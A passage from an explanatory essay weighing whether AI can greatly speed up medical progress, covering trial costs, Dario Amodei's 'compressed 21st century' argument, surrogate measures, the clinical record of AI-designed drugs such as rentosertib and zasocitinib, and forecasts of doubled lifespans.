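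Trials are also expensive. The industry spends about $140 billion a year testing drugs in people, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, and regulators approve only around 12% of the candidates. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, counts 79 new drugs that reached patients worldwide in 2025, which works out to roughly $1.8 billion of trials for each new drug. Companies want that money back, so they tend to research drugs they can sell at high prices. Wellcome notes that cancer attracts funding, while funding is hard to get for many infectious diseases.

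Even a cure does not end a disease by itself. Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis with cheap drugs for decades, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries. A machine that discovered another cure would save some of them, particularly those with drug-resistant strains, but many die because nobody diagnoses them or they cannot get or complete treatment.

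### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist and now runs Anthropic, gave the most developed reply in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He accepts that data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of biology would limit even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would invent methods, design experiments and run them through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. He thinks critics go wrong by imagining AI as a tool for analysing data already collected.

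His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
3. Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
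4. Most do not depend on one another, so machines could work on many at once.
5. Powerful AI could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that machines could fit 100 years into one, because researchers must repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

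CRISPR is a weaker example than it appears. During those 25 years, biologists were also doing experiments to learn what the system did and which parts it needed, so the delay was not all missed opportunity. Looking back at successes also leaves out the ideas that seemed just as promising and failed. Still, a cleverer researcher might find a plan that needs fewer experiments, whereas the table above assumes that the machine carries out the same plan as people would.

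Drug companies already report this. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic* (November 2026) describes how Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule, each taking eight weeks. With AI it needs three rounds of four weeks, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Most of each round was spent making and testing molecules, so better choices saved physical work as well as thought. Sanofi skipped a dosing study for an asthma drug and saved at least a year.

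Amodei has a similar answer about clinical trials. He blames regulators for some of the delay, but thinks most of it arises because the typical drug barely works, so researchers need huge trials to detect its benefit. For example, suppose that 10% of patients with a disease die within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that lowers this to 9%, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group. If the drug lowers it to 5%, they need only about 430 in each group. They can recruit patients for the smaller trial far more quickly, though they must still wait to see who dies.

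He gives the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised within nine months, as an example of speed. They worked very well against an infection that large numbers of people were catching every week, so the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers soon became obvious. Proving that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease could take many years, even if the drug worked equally well.

### Could a machine avoid the waiting?

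Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting by using a surrogate measure, an early sign that stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, doctors can measure blood pressure within a month, and it is a good guide to the risk of a stroke years later. A very intelligent machine might find many more such signs.

It is hard to know which surrogate measures to trust. Novartis developed pelacarsen to lower lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood that doctors associate with heart disease. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), but the company said in September 2026 that the drug had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in a large trial. To validate a surrogate, researchers have to follow patients until the real outcome occurs, so the surrogate can save time only for later drugs. Shaywitz adds that a company that pays for this work cannot easily keep its competitors from benefiting,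 and suggests that charities and governments may have to pay instead.

Validating a treatment for ageing could take decades. Insilico Medicine says that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements of the body. Nobody has yet shown that people live longer when a drug lowers their reading on such a clock.

Machines might also replace patients with simulations. In July 2026 a Copenhagen company, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several large trials before the results were known. Five of the first six were right, which is promising, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well 11% of the time. The one mistake was predicting success for pelacarsen, where the surrogate was also misleading.

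A simulation of a whole cell or patient needs data that do not yet exist. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* contrasts biology with weather forecasting, where scientists have equations that describe the atmosphere. If nobody has recorded how a disease develops inside a living body, a machine cannot simulate it accurately. McCarty hopes for a virtual cell that would let biologists do experiments on a computer. He thinks AI will help, but that getting there depends on faster and cheaper laboratory work. Simulation could eventually remove much of the waiting, but collecting the necessary data will take a long time first.

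### How drugs made with AI have fared

By mid-November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Researchers had counted 129 candidates at 69 companies in March, most of them in early development.

Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in more patients. Rentosertib's 12-week trial was phase 2. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, put 71 patients into four groups, three on different doses and one on a placebo. They measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that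 this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. Existing drugs only slow the decline, so an improvement would be important. But each group had only about 18 patients, and chance could account for the difference. The phase 3 trial should settle whether the drug works, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

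Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has much stronger results. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in the two main trials, psoriasis improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks in 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib, 17% and 16% of those on an older pill, and 5% and 4% of those on a placebo. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

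It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its designers combined machine learning with software that simulates the physics of molecules. It also acts on a protein that another company's psoriasis drug already targets, which makes it, in Koller's terms, a better key for a known lock. Doctors can also judge a psoriasis drug unusually quickly, because they can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared.

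AI has helped most quickly with a drug that already existed. BenevolentAI used it to search for medicines that might work against Covid and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Trials confirmed that it helped, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use, as *Precision oncology in the age of AI* recounts. Doctors already knew the drug's side effects, which saved years of the usual work.

Other drug candidates have failed for ordinary reasons. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, never got beyond an early trial. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of such setbacks.

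The overall success rates fit Koller's argument fairly well. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that close to 90% of molecules discovered with AI succeed in phase 1, against 40% to 65% of earlier drugs, but finds no advantage in phase 2, where about 40% succeed either way. The higher phase 1 rate still means that more drugs get through phase 2. If 100 drugs enter trials, 36 get through both phases when 90 pass phase 1, compared with 20 when 50 do. Some of the phase 1 advantage may exist because companies have mostly used AI on familiar targets, where dangerous surprises are less likely.

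PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a higher phase 2 success rate, 45% for firms built around AI compared with 29% for the industry. Roland makes a fairer comparison, between small companies that use AI and other small companies, and finds an advantage in phase 1 but none in phase 2. Both comparisons are based on few drugs.

So far, none of this has made drug development faster overall. Roland found that total development time grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to recruit patients. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects that within a decade AI could cut the average development time from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes that 12% of drugs entering human trials will win approval, up from 8% by his count. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the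 protein-structure program AlphaFold, has suggested that AI could help solve all diseases within a decade. Aliza Apple of the drug company Eli Lilly said of such promises, "It would be great for them to cure one". Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, had not begun a human trial by late November 2026.

### Doubling the human lifespan

In his essay, Amodei also reasons that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a compressed twenty-first century could double it again to 150 (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). At Davos in January 2025, he said this might take as little as five to ten years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025).

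The forecast claims that AI could do a century's work in a decade and that a century's work would double the lifespan. The second claim is much harder to defend. American life expectancy rose from 70.2 years in 1965 to 79.0 in 2024, or about 15 years per century. If AI fitted a hundred years of progress at that pace into ten, life expectancy would reach 94. The earlier doubling came largely from preventing child deaths, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would take different treatments. Life expectancy would reach 150 only if the decade of AI research included a discovery that scientists without AI might not make in a century. He also says that research on ageing needs a faster way to test drugs, which is the surrogate problem again.

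In *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017) speculated that a superintelligence could bring the probability of death close to zero by copying minds into computers or building new bodies. By their figures, AI's progress doubles every year and a person's risk of death doubles every seven years, so they suggested that AI's progress might outpace the risk of death. But the two would cancel out only if better AI lowered the risk of death by a predictable amount, and they do not show that it would.

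Amodei's recent remarks are more cautious. In November 2026 he said that AI could substantially speed up experiments and trials, but that these would still take time. He also said he hoped fewer families would "miss a cure by a few years".

### Giant strides every month

Mathematics has come close to the pace that Good predicted for medicine. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The models needed no new measurements and could find out almost at once whether an argument worked. The first patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial began treatment about six weeks before that proof and will not finish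 until September 2027.

Medicine could still reach a monthly pace if machines ran many projects at once. Suppose they start 500 every month, each needs five years of experiments and trials, and 12% succeed. Patients would get no new treatments for five years, then 60 every month. Good expected the strides to begin as soon as the machines existed, but they could begin years later and still come very quickly.

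Such a programme would have 30,000 projects under way at any time, all competing for laboratories and patients. At the present cost of trials per new drug, it would also need nearly $1.3 trillion a year, unless better drugs made the trials much smaller. The number of treatments is also a poor measure of medical progress, since most diseases remain even though 2025 brought 79 new drugs, more than six a month.
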